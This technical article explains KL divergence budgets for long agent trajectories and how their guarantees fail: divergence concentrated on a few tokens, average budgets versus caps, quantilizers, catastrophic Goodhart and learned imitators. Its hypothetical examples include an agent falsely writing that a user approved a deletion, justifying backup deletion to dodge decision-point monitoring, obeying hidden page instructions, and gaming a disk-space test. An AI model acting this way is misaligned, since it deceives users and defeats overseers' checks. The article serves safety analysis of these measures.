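# How a small divergence budget can be spent on a few decisive tokens in long agent trajectories

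## What a divergence budget is and why long agent tasks test it

A divergence budget is an upper limit on how far an AI agent's behaviour over a whole task may depart from that of a policy its developers already trust. The idea comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a family of training methods that make a model's rewarded actions more likely. Models trained with unrestrained RL often learn to score well in ways their designers did not want, and a standard remedy is to keep the trained model close to one whose behaviour the designers know. Developers first used this remedy on chatbots, which produce one reply at a time. Agents now write thousands of tokens in a single task, and it is less clear what staying close means over that length.

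### Agents, tokens and policies

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the preceding text, and the software running it draws one. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Some of the text it writes is commands, which a program executes, and the results are returned to the model as more text. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, divides an agent's output into free text, which doesn't change the outside world, and actions, which fetch new information or change something.

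A *policy* is the rule that supplies the probabilities. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a map from the history so far to a probability distribution over the next action. Since an agent's actions consist of tokens, one can also treat each token as an action. A *trajectory* is everything the agent writes and observes in one task. The *reference policy* is the trusted policy from which we measure deviation, often the same model before its latest round of training.

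### KL divergence at a single choice

Suppose an agent's disk has filled up and it must either compress some old logs or delete them. The reference compresses with probability 0.9 and deletes with probability 0.1. After further training, the agent does each half the time. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

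The divergence is the average, weighted by the agent's probabilities, of the logarithm of the agent's probability for each option over the reference's. In this example it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. An agent that always deletes has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), about 2.3 nats. In general, an agent that always makes a choice the reference makes with probability q has a divergence of ln(1/q) nats.

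The divergence depends on whose choices are averaged over. Averaging over the reference's choices instead of the agent's gives 0.37 nats for the agent that deletes half the time, and infinity for the agent that always deletes, because the reference often does something that this agent never does. From here on, the average is over the agent's behaviour unless stated otherwise.

### From one choice to a whole trajectory

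A trajectory's probability is a long product. Some factors belong to the agent (how likely it was to write this, given the history) and some to the environment (how likely the file system or website was to answer like that, given what the agent did). When the agent and the reference face the same environment, the environment's factors are the same in both products. In the ratio of the two, as Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, spell out, they cancel. Only the policies' own probabilities remain, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum:

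$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history before step $t$. This is the chain rule for KL divergence, by which the *trajectory KL* equals the expected sum of the per-token KLs. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) proves it for conversations and tool use and notes that its results also hold token by token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states the token version directly. The environment still affects the expected sum because it helps determine which histories the agent reaches, and the expectation is taken over those histories. A divergence budget is an upper limit on this expected sum.

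The sum is easy to confuse with three other numbers. In this example, the agent with the full disk writes five tokens, "Disk full, delete logs". To keep the arithmetic short, each position has two options, and their probabilities don't depend on earlier tokens.

| Token written | Agent's probability | Reference's probability | Per-token KL | Log-ratio of the token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.017 | 0.054 |
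| full | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.017 | 0.054 |
| , | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.017 | 0.054 |
| delete | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.511 | 1.609 |
| logs | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.017 | 0.054 |

The *sum* of the per-token KLs is 0.58 nats, which in this simple case is the trajectory KL. The *mean* is 0.12 nats per token, and the *maximum* is 0.51, at "delete". The *likelihood ratio* is specific to this trajectory. The last column adds up to 1.83, so the agent is e^1.83, or about 6.2, times as likely as the reference to write exactly these five tokens. If it had written "compress" in the fourth position, the ratio would have been 0.69, but the sum, mean and maximum would have been the same. A budget limits the average log-ratio over all the trajectories the agent might produce. A *likelihood-ratio cap* is stricter because it limits the ratio for every trajectory, so this agent satisfies a budget of 1 nat but violates a cap of 5.

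If the agent continues for another 95 tokens on which it and the reference agent agree exactly, the sum, the maximum and the likelihood ratio don't change, but the mean falls from 0.12 to 0.006 nats per token. A developer who tolerates a mean of 0.01 would reject the short trajectory and accept the long one, though the agent is just as likely to delete the logs in both.

A trained agent can differ little from its base model on each action but greatly over a whole trajectory. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2026) used a base model to score the actions of its RL-trained version on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The average surprise per action (the negative log-probability) was 12.20, against 10.25 for the base model's own actions, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. Yet the log-likelihood ratio accumulated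 over successful trajectories reached about 228 for the trained agent, against 26 for the base model. So nearly every action was within the base model's usual range, but the base model would almost never produce the whole trajectory. The two measures are not fully comparable, because the 228 includes the agent's reasoning and the 12.20 covers only its actions, so some of the gap may come from differences in the reasoning.

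### Why stay near a reference at all

Designers can rarely write down what they want, so they train on a proxy, such as a learned score or a test suite. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that a designer picks a proxy because it tracks the true goal on some familiar range of behaviour. In the paper's traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed. When cars drive as humans do, higher speed goes with shorter commutes. But an RL policy that optimizes speed learns to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so ordinary driving would not have shown the designer that average speed could rise while commutes got longer. A divergence budget is meant to keep the agent near familiar behaviour, where somebody has checked the proxy.

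Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If proxy and true reward have correlation r on the reference's behaviour, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

with each gain counted in standard deviations of its own reward under the reference. The χ² term is another measure of divergence, one that punishes large probability ratios much harder than KL does. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the agent has to gain more than 0.6 standard deviations on the proxy before the theorem promises any real gain.

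χ² compares *occupancy measures*, the distributions of states and actions that each policy visits over time, rather than the probabilities of actions at each step. For a chatbot that gives one reply, the two comparisons are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once models use tools over many turns, because slightly changing the action probabilities in one state can make bad states much more likely later. They also prove that penalties on action probabilities, with almost no exceptions, cannot give this kind of guarantee. However, the KL penalty they define for comparison is a discounted average over steps, so it has the same weakness as the mean in the example above. A limit on the undiscounted sum is a stronger constraint.

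On a more hopeful view, staying close to a base model known to be good provides most of a model's safety. In an old thought experiment, a machine told to get someone's mother out of a burning building does so by blowing up the building. Game-playing systems of the 2010s often failed in this way, and language models have seemed to do so less. One explanation is that newer RL methods shift probability from worse actions to better ones and limit how much the action probabilities move in any one update. A model that has learned to prefer carrying her through the front door to leaving her inside has no reason to start using explosives, however well they would score, unless it has already tried something similar and succeeded. On this view, training with a KL penalty starts from behaviour known to be reasonably safe and improves on it only within a set limit.

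*RL's Razor* lends this some support. It reports that, among the many solutions to a new task, RL on the model's own output tends towards those closest in KL to the original model, whereas training on supplied examples can end up arbitrarily far from it. However, the closest solution that earns the reward may still be harmful.

Skeptics reply that the penalty prevents gibberish and keeps individual sentences natural but does little to restrain long-term plans. A model can write many paragraphs of fluent, plausible reasoning that lead up to cheating on the task. Even the optimists accept that a small change in the distribution of actions isn't the same as a small change in the distribution of outcomes, which is what people care about.

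The chain rule shows where the two sides disagree. If an outlandish plan takes hundreds of tokens that are very unlikely under the reference, it uses a great deal of the divergence budget. If it takes one unlikely choice, after which every sentence follows naturally, that choice accounts for nearly all the divergence. Which case applies depends on the reference and the plan.

### Ten thousand tokens, three commitments

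Long tasks make the problem worse. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens, and three of them commit it to something irreversible, such as a deletion, a payment, or a message to a customer. A limit on the total divergence would allow all of it to fall on those three tokens.

Ten thousand tokens is a realistic length for an agent's output. On graph-analysis tasks in *GABench* (2026), an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote between about 6,000 and 18,000 tokens on average, depending on the type of task. In *NatureBench* (2026), where coding agents try to match published scientific results, GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 31,900 tokens per case and read 8.25 million. Coding agents typically read far more than they write. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that input dominates the cost because each round feeds the whole history back into the model. Only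 the tokens the model generates count against a divergence budget. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain this for search agents in *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, where retrieved passages serve as context and are left out of the sum. They add that small drift per token need not mean small divergence over the trajectory. A mean of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens, which is enough for the agent to always make three choices that the reference model would each make about once in 28 tries.

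Few of the 10,000 tokens matter much. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) describe a coding agent that makes a handful of consequential decisions, such as whether the bug is in the parser or the optimizer and which file to patch. On many other turns the options are interchangeable, such as running the full test suite or only the failing test. They call a turn routine if the distribution of final results is the same whichever action the agent takes, and critical otherwise. The share of critical turns is the *decision density*. They acknowledge that exact indifference is an idealization, but many turns come close to it.

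The matching idea for single tokens is the *pivotal token*, one whose choice changes the outcome far more than most tokens do. The term comes from Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which finds such tokens by having a model continue many times from each point in a solution and counting how often it reaches the right answer. In one maths problem, the model started with a 31% chance of success, and the word "negative" turned likely failure into likely success. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) applied the same test to tokens at which the chance of success drops sharply.

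Pivotal tokens are not reliably the improbable ones, or the ones where two models disagree most. "Negative" had a probability of 0.31, and many tokens in the same solution were far less likely but changed little. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found almost no correlation between a token's probability and its chance of redirecting the text. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) looked at 200 kinds of token on which a student model's KL from its teacher stayed high through training. Only 3.5% of them seemed to matter for results on a maths test and 1.5% on a test of following instructions. These identifications are exploratory, since no single token remained significant after correction for multiple testing. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) found that when a model's prompt was changed, the largest shifts in likelihood fell mostly on discourse markers and easily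 substituted wording.

Harmless changes of style also use up nats, so the budget has to be large enough to allow them. But that room isn't reserved for style, so an agent that keeps the reference's style can use the whole budget on its three commitments.

A monitor might look at *decision points*, where an action such as a command, transaction or tool call takes effect in the world, or at *divergence points*, where the agent's token probabilities differ strongly from the reference's. The two can be far apart. In the full-disk example, the agent might write early in its reasoning that the user has already approved deleting the logs, where the reference would have written that the user should be asked. The agent issues the delete command two thousand tokens later. By then the false approval is part of the history, and the reference, given that same history, would very probably issue the command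 as well. The per-token KL at the decision point is then close to zero, and nearly all of the divergence is in the earlier sentence about approval, which did not itself change any files.

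## Theory: what a few decisive choices cost and what the budget still bounds

Suppose the reference issues some harmful command in a fraction q of its trajectories, and a newly trained agent issues it in a larger fraction p. However the agent manages this, its trajectory KL is at least

$$d(p\,\|\,q) = p\,\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is the smallest divergence, in nats, needed to raise the command's probability from q to p. It doesn't depend on the length of the trajectory.

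### The price of a choice

To see where the formula comes from, sort every possible trajectory into two piles, those that contain the command and those that don't. The trajectory KL then splits exactly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{ref}}) = d(p\,\|\,q) + p\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{with}} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{without}}$$

The last two terms measure how differently the agent and the reference spread their probability within each pile. Neither can be negative, so the total is at least d(p‖q). An agent reaches this minimum if it changes only how often the command occurs and spreads its probability within each pile as the reference does. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training language models to solve maths problems, uses the same inequality to calculate how far training must move a model from its reference.

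When p is 1, the formula reduces to ln(1/q). So an agent that always issues a command the reference issues 1% of the time uses 4.6 nats of divergence, or 0.00046 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. A mean limit of 0.01 nats per token would allow 100 nats over that length, enough to make 21 such commands certain.

Because the required divergence rises steadily with p, we can also solve the formula for the highest probability of the command that a given budget allows. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) does this for a different purpose, planning against the worst environment within a fixed KL distance, and finds the worst-case probability as the unique solution of the same equation. A budget of 0.1 nats can raise the command's probability from 0.1% to about 3.75%. Over a hundred tasks, the chance of issuing the command at least once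 then rises from about 10% for the reference to 98% for the agent.

The table gives the minimum price in nats for a few other cases.

| Reference's probability | Raise to 1% | Raise to 10% | Raise to 50% | Make certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.14 | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.37 | 2.76 | 6.91 |
| 1 in a million | 0.082 | 1.06 | 6.21 | 13.82 |

The divergence needed to make a command certain grows only logarithmically with the command's rarity, so a one-in-a-million command needs just twice as much as a one-in-a-thousand command. How often the command is issued matters a lot. Issuing the one-in-a-million command on 1% of tasks uses 0.08 nats, less than a hundredth of the divergence needed to issue it every time.

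For several commitments in one trajectory, the relevant q is the reference's probability of making all of them. Three unrelated commands at 1% each use 13.8 nats in total. But commitments are often related. If the reference rarely opens the payment page but nearly always fills in the form and confirms once it is there, always doing all three requires little more divergence than always opening the page.

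### A limit on the average and a limit on every run

If an event has a probability of e^−30 under the reference, or about one in ten trillion, making it certain requires 30 nats of divergence. A developer who sets a budget of 10 nats might expect that to prevent the event.

The agent can produce the event in about 35% of its trajectories. The log-ratio of agent to reference is then about 29 on those runs and slightly below zero on the rest, which averages 10. The agent can therefore deviate fully on some runs because it hardly deviates on the others. Its ordinary random sampling of tokens is enough to select those runs. It only needs a 35% chance of writing the first token of the unusual path, and near-certainty at each step after that.

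A useful approximation follows from the price formula:

$$p \;\le\; \frac{\text{budget} + \ln 2}{\ln(1/q)}$$

This ceiling falls very slowly as q shrinks. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give an extreme example in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They used an automated search to find token strings that a reward model (a network trained to score a chatbot's replies) would score highly. The best string they found has a probability of about e^−1340 under the chatbot Llama 2. Yet a policy that writes this string 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like Llama 2, diverges from Llama 2 by only 13.35 nats.

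A likelihood-ratio cap rules this out. If no trajectory may become more than e^10 times as likely as it is under the reference, then summing over the trajectories that contain the event shows that its probability is at most e^10 × e^−30, or about 2 in a billion.

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) apply both kinds of limit to copyright. They bound the probability of an output substantially similar to a particular copyrighted work, using as the reference a model trained without access to that work. With a cap, they get the bound just given. With a limit on expected KL, they must also assume that the log-ratio stays close to its average on nearly every run. If it stayed within 10% of 10 nats on all but a fraction δ of runs, the event above would have probability at most 6 in a billion plus δ. For the agent that deviates on 35% of its runs,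 the log-ratio is never near 10, so the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

A cap isn't always suitable, because harmless drift counts towards it too. If an agent drifts from its reference by 10 nats over a long task, all of it in phrasing, many of its trajectories will exceed a cap of e^10. In measurements by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, an RL-trained agent reached log-ratios of about 228 on its successful runs at command-line tasks, so a cap tight enough to exclude rare disasters may also exclude most of what the training achieved.

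### Quantilizers

In AI safety, bounds like the cap go back to *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. A 0.1-quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that somebody trusts, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score, then picks at random from the top 10%, in proportion to their original probabilities. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was, so if costs can't be negative, the expected cost is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, even if the designer doesn't know which actions are costly.

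Drawing ten plans from the reference and carrying out the best one gives the same limit on the ratio, because each plan has only ten chances to be drawn.

A 0.1-quantilizer that picks whole trajectories has a trajectory KL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If a disaster has a reference probability of one in a million, the quantilizer's chance of causing it is at most one in 100,000. An arbitrary agent with the same KL could cause it in about 20% of its runs. So an agent's KL alone isn't enough to tell whether it behaves like a quantilizer or is far more dangerous.

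*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when Taylor's guarantee holds. It splits the true value of an action into the part the designer specified and an unspecified part. Suppose the unspecified part is never a gain, and its average loss under the reference is at most $1. Then its average loss under a 0.1-quantilizer is at most $10, and no other strategy that guarantees this limit has a higher expected score on the specified part. But if the unspecified part can also be a gain of up to c dollars, the limit on the average loss rises by 9c. This is because large gains on some of the reference's actions may offset heavy losses on others in the average, and the quantilizer might select the actions with the losses. If neither gains nor losses are limited, only copying the reference exactly has any guarantee.

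Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. They beat RL agents trained on the misleading score in all three, as judged by the true measure. They clearly beat plain imitation only on a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee applied. His quantilizers were networks trained on a limited set of demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

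According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One way this can happen is that increases in probability multiply across steps. If an agent quantilizes each step separately and can make an action ten times likelier each time, it can make a particular sequence a thousand times likelier after three steps and ten billion times likelier after ten. To keep the factor at ten, the agent has to choose among whole trajectories. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the resulting policy.

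### Paying before the action

The divergence formula uses the command's probability over the whole trajectory, which can differ greatly from its probability at the moment the agent issues it.

Suppose an agent is cleaning up a server. In 1% of its trajectories, the reference writes a planning sentence such as "The old backups are redundant, so the first step is to remove them." It deletes the backups with probability 90% after writing such a sentence and 0.1% otherwise.

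An agent trying to delete the backups could skip the sentence and always issue the command. This uses ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats, of divergence, all of it at the command. Writing the sentence first uses less, about 4.7 nats in total. Always writing the sentence takes ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, and then always issuing the command takes another ln(1/0.9), or 0.1 nats. Nearly all the divergence therefore falls on the sentence, just as it fell on the false approval in the full-disk example.

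Across both routes, the reference deletes the backups in 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1%, of its trajectories. The formula therefore gives a minimum divergence of 4.61 nats for deleting the backups every time, and the agent that always writes the sentence comes within about 0.1 nats of that minimum. If the agent only needs to delete the backups 90% of the time, it can write the sentence and then follow the reference exactly, with zero divergence at the command.

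In practice, the agent could write any of several such sentences, such as that the backups are corrupt, that the user asked for their removal, or that a newer copy exists elsewhere. If the reference writes ten different sentences of this kind, each in 0.5% of its trajectories, then it writes one of them in 5%, and an agent that always writes one of them uses only 3.0 nats of divergence. The divergence needed depends on how often the reference writes any justification that leads it to the action. This is hard to estimate from the probability of the command itself, and a developer who looked only at the 0.1% would overestimate the divergence needed.

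All this can happen without the agent planning how to use its divergence budget. RL with a KL penalty favours whichever policy earns the reward with the least divergence. If deleting backups earns reward, perhaps because the test only checks for free disk space, the penalty favours leading up to the deletion with plausible reasoning over issuing the command abruptly.

### Can small changes in behaviour escape the bound?

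Laidlaw and colleagues objected to comparing actions because a small change in an action can have a large effect on the outcome. For example, a single wrong character in a command can wipe a disk.

The *data-processing inequality* gives a general answer for the trajectory KL. We can read an outcome, such as which files exist at the end, from the trajectory, so we can sort trajectories into piles by outcome, as before but with more than two piles. The KL between the agent's and the reference's distributions over outcomes can't exceed the KL between their distributions over trajectories. This still holds if the outcome also depends on later chance events, as long as those events respond in the same way to both policies. The bound therefore applies however strongly the environment amplifies a small difference. An agent with a trajectory KL of 0.1 nats can't raise the probability of a wiped disk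 from 0.1% to more than 3.75%, whether wiping it takes one character or a thousand.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this inequality to token sequences, along with *Pinsker's inequality*, which limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2). At 0.1 nats, the limit is 22 percentage points. This is nearly exact for an event with a 50% probability, which can rise to about 72%. For rare events, the formula for the divergence needed to raise an event's probability gives a much tighter limit. Above 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit because √(KL/2) exceeds 1.

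A divergence budget for the whole task also limits small changes that add up over many steps. Suppose that at each of 10,000 steps, the reference makes a fatal mistake with probability one in a million and the agent does so with probability one in 10,000. The divergence per step is only 0.00036 nats, so an observer of any one step would have trouble telling the two apart. Over the whole task, though, the reference's chance of at least one fatal mistake is 1% and the agent's is 63%. The per-step divergences add up to 3.6 nats if the task continues after a mistake, and any rise from 1% to 63% requires at least 2.3 nats, so a budget of 1 nat would have excluded this agent.

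So the objection works against limits on the mean per-token KL, and not against limits on the sum. Part of the disagreement about KL penalties seems to come from mixing up the two. (A limit on the sum still allows a large divergence at a single token, if the agent rarely reaches it.)

Divergence can also be averaged across tasks. Suppose one task in a thousand contains an unusual feature, such as a particular customer's name, and on those tasks the agent always makes a choice that the reference makes once in a million times. This adds 13.8 nats on each of those tasks but only 0.014 nats to the average over all tasks. A developer who checks the average over a large test set would see almost no divergence. Vyas and colleagues avoid this by requiring their limit to hold for every prompt.

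An agent can also get around the budget when the reference already gives the harmful choice some probability. Vyas and colleagues discuss the prompt "print the following text", followed by a copyrighted text. Even a model that has never seen the text will print it, so copying it involves no divergence. They regard this as acceptable for copyright, since a word processor would do the same. It is more worrying for an agent. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to send the user's files to a stranger, and the reference obeys such instructions 60% of the time. An agent that always obeys them has a divergence of 0.51 nats, and one that obeys them 60% of the time has a divergence of zero. A reference trained to imitate people may also give a harmful command some probability just because its predictions of what they would do are uncertain.

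The data-processing inequality limits how far the agent's outcomes can move from the reference's. Staying close to the reference gives little assurance on kinds of input where nobody has checked how the reference behaves.

### When the harm is too large for its probability

So far the budget has limited the probability of an event. Developers usually care about expected harm, and a limit on probability may be of little use if the harm is large enough.

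Suppose a trading agent can mistakenly transfer $1 billion, and the reference does this once in a million tasks. The reference's expected loss is $1,000 per task. A divergence budget of 0.1 nats lets the agent raise the probability of the mistake to about 1.2%, for an expected loss of about $12 million per task. With a likelihood-ratio cap of e^0.1, the expected loss would be at most about $1,105 per task.

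The general result for KL uses an exponential average. Let h be the harm done in a trajectory. For every positive number λ,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big)$$

The proof is short. Multiply the reference's probability for each trajectory by e^(λh), which favours harmful trajectories, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The agent's KL from this "tilted" distribution works out as

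$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]$$

Since a KL divergence can't be negative, rearranging gives the bound. The tilted distribution is the worst case because it has the highest expected harm of any distribution with the same KL.

If the reference's losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1,000, the best choice of λ gives a maximum expected loss of about $3,100 for an agent with a budget of 1 nat and $13,600 for one with 10 nats. Such losses are *light-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a loss above x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows. Kwa and colleagues use the same tilting argument to show that for any light-tailed quantity, a limit on KL also limits how high the average can go, and that average approaches the reference's as the KL goes to zero.

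Rare losses can grow much more than the average, however. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers the loss that a developer should expect to see exceeded about once in N runs, and proves that it can increase by any amount while the KL stays as small as one likes, provided N is large enough. The proof mixes in much worse runs with a weight of 2/N. For the exponential losses above and an N of one million, this can raise the one-in-a-million loss from $13,800 to over $1 million with a KL of at most 0.003 nats. The average loss rises by only about $2, but a company that runs an agent a million times would probably care more about the rare loss.

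For *heavy-tailed* losses, the budget doesn't bound even the average. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so the exponential average in the bound is infinite for every λ, and the bound gives no finite limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that a better proof couldn't fix this, because for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL from the first.

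Their construction can be illustrated with numbers. If the reference's chance of losing more than x dollars is 1/x² for x above 1, its average loss is $2, and losses above $1 million occur once in a trillion runs. Raising their frequency to once in 10,000 runs, with everything else kept in proportion, increases the average loss to about $202 at a KL of 0.0017 nats. Raising the frequency of losses above $1 billion to once in 10 million runs also gives an average of about $202, but the KL is only 0.0000024 nats. As the threshold rises, the losses grow faster than the KL needed to give them a fixed probability, so a high enough threshold can reach any target average with negligible KL.

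Kwa and colleagues mainly study reward rather than loss. If the reward is the sum of true usefulness and a heavy-tailed error, some policies earn an enormous average reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while being no more useful than it. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result carries over to language models, because one can reweight whole texts by reward and then compute the next-token probabilities that would produce the new distribution. The KL of the whole trajectory is still small, so measuring the sum instead of the mean per token doesn't help. They add that measuring KL over visited states instead of actions doesn't help either.

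The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the final text and that writing a token has no random effects. These assumptions fit a chatbot better than an agent whose tools can return different results each time.

Showing that such policies exist is also much weaker than showing that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues write that the bad policies are "just one family of high-performing policies", and that the outcome depends on how training goes. They think it more likely that both the reward and the KL would keep growing, in which case usefulness might grow as well. RL can only reinforce trajectories that occur during training, and a developer who looked for outliers would have a good chance of noticing one with an absurdly high reward. This is less reassuring if the agent could work out in advance where the extreme rewards are.

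The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also appear to be light-tailed. They scored tens of thousands of token sequences, and the distributions mostly looked close to normal, though one set of random sequences was ambiguous. The string that used 13.35 nats of divergence raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. They didn't search all possible strings, so they can't rule out a heavy tail further out. It's also unclear how far these results apply to agents that handle money, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward to a fixed range would remove the heavy tail from the training signal, but a trading agent would then have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both fell below the range.

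Stricter measures of divergence can still bound the expected loss when its tail is heavy. If the likelihood ratio is capped at 10 and losses can't be negative, the expected loss is at most ten times the reference's, however heavy the tail. A limit on χ², the measure Laidlaw and colleagues use, gives a bound if the loss has finite variance under the reference. The expected loss can then differ from the reference's by at most √χ² times the loss's standard deviation under the reference.

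The difficulty is again the length of the task. Sun and colleagues show that the χ² over whole trajectories is at least e^KL − 1, where KL is the summed per-token divergence. To keep χ² at 1, the summed KL must stay below 0.69 nats, or about 0.00007 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. At 0.001 nats per token over the same length, χ² is at least 22,000, and the bound on the change in average loss is at least 148 standard deviations.

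## Theory: when the reference is itself a learned imitator

How much of the divergence budget a choice uses depends on q, the probability that the reference policy assigns to it. If the reference is the behavior of trusted people, such as a company's system administrators, nobody can compute q directly. Developers instead train a model to predict what such people do, and measure the agent's divergence from that model. The budget used then depends on the model's q, which can be much higher than the probability that the people would make the same choice.

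### Three policies

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study how much protection the budget still gives. The *trusted* policy τ is how the people act, the *base* policy β is a model trained to imitate them, and the *proposed* policy π is the agent after RL. The people are trusted only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. The developer wants KL(π‖τ) to be small. The budget keeps KL(π‖β) small, and training the base policy on the people's records keeps KL(τ‖β) small.

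Their Proposition 1 states that KL(π‖τ) can be infinite even when KL(π‖β) and KL(τ‖β) are both small. Suppose the administrators (τ) never wipe a disk, the base (β) wipes one 0.5% of the time, and the agent (π) copies the base exactly. Then KL(π‖β) is zero and KL(τ‖β) is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because the agent sometimes does what the administrators never do. The general proof replaces 0.5% with ε/2, for any positive ε up to 1. KL(π‖β) is still zero, KL(τ‖β) is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε, and KL(π‖τ) is still infinite.

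An agent that copies the base is no worse than the base. But RL can raise the probability of wiping from 0.5% to 100% with a divergence from the base of ln(1/0.005), or 5.3 nats. If divergence were measured from the administrators themselves, who never wipe, no finite budget would allow any wiping.

The cause is the direction of the divergence that training reduces. A predictor is penalized heavily for giving low probability to something people do, but very little for giving a small probability to something they never do. Even ideal predictors have only this one-sided guarantee. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), which credits the underlying theory to Ray Solomonoff, presents it as a limit on the total KL over time from the true source to the predictor, proportional to the length of the shortest program that generates the data. The KL is averaged over histories that the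 source produces. An agent trained for reward may get into situations that people never would, and the guarantee doesn't apply there.

### What a careful predictor can't exclude

Theorem 1 concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor. It starts with candidate models of how people act, each with a weight, and predicts with their weighted average. After every action, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, so models that predict poorly lose weight. In *Solomonoff induction*, the version that Cohen and colleagues use, the candidates are all the computer programs that can make predictions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, which formalizes a preference for simple explanations.

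Suppose all the administrators' records date from before 2030. Each program on the list has a twin with one added clause, "from 1 January 2030, delete every backup". If the clause takes 50 bits, the twin starts with 2^−50 of the original's weight. The two make identical predictions about every record before 2030, so these records can't change the ratio. On that date, the twins together still hold at least 2^−50 of the total weight. An agent that starts deleting backups that day therefore uses at most 50 × ln 2, or about 35 nats, of its divergence budget. The same limit holds if it keeps deleting them for a year, because the twins predict all the later deletions too.

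The theorem replaces the date with any event E that hasn't yet happened in the history, and the deletions with a search for a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. There is then a policy π that earns more than a chosen target v, with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) \;\le\; \Delta \ln 2, \qquad \Delta = K(E) + K(U) + K\big(v\,\beta(h)\big) + d$$

K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The first term describes the event. The second describes the agent's utility function U, which can be as short as "add up the rewards". The third describes the target multiplied by β(h), the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, which the search needs in order to know when to stop. The constant d covers the code for the search, for updating the weights and for a few if-statements. (The theorem as printed divides by ln 2 instead of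 multiplying, which makes its bound about twice as large, but the proof supports the smaller number.)

An intricate plan can have a short description because the program contains only an instruction to search for the plan. The description length doesn't depend on computing time. It also doesn't depend on how long the agent acts after the event, except that U may have to specify when to stop counting rewards, and a number near a million takes fewer than about 30 bits.

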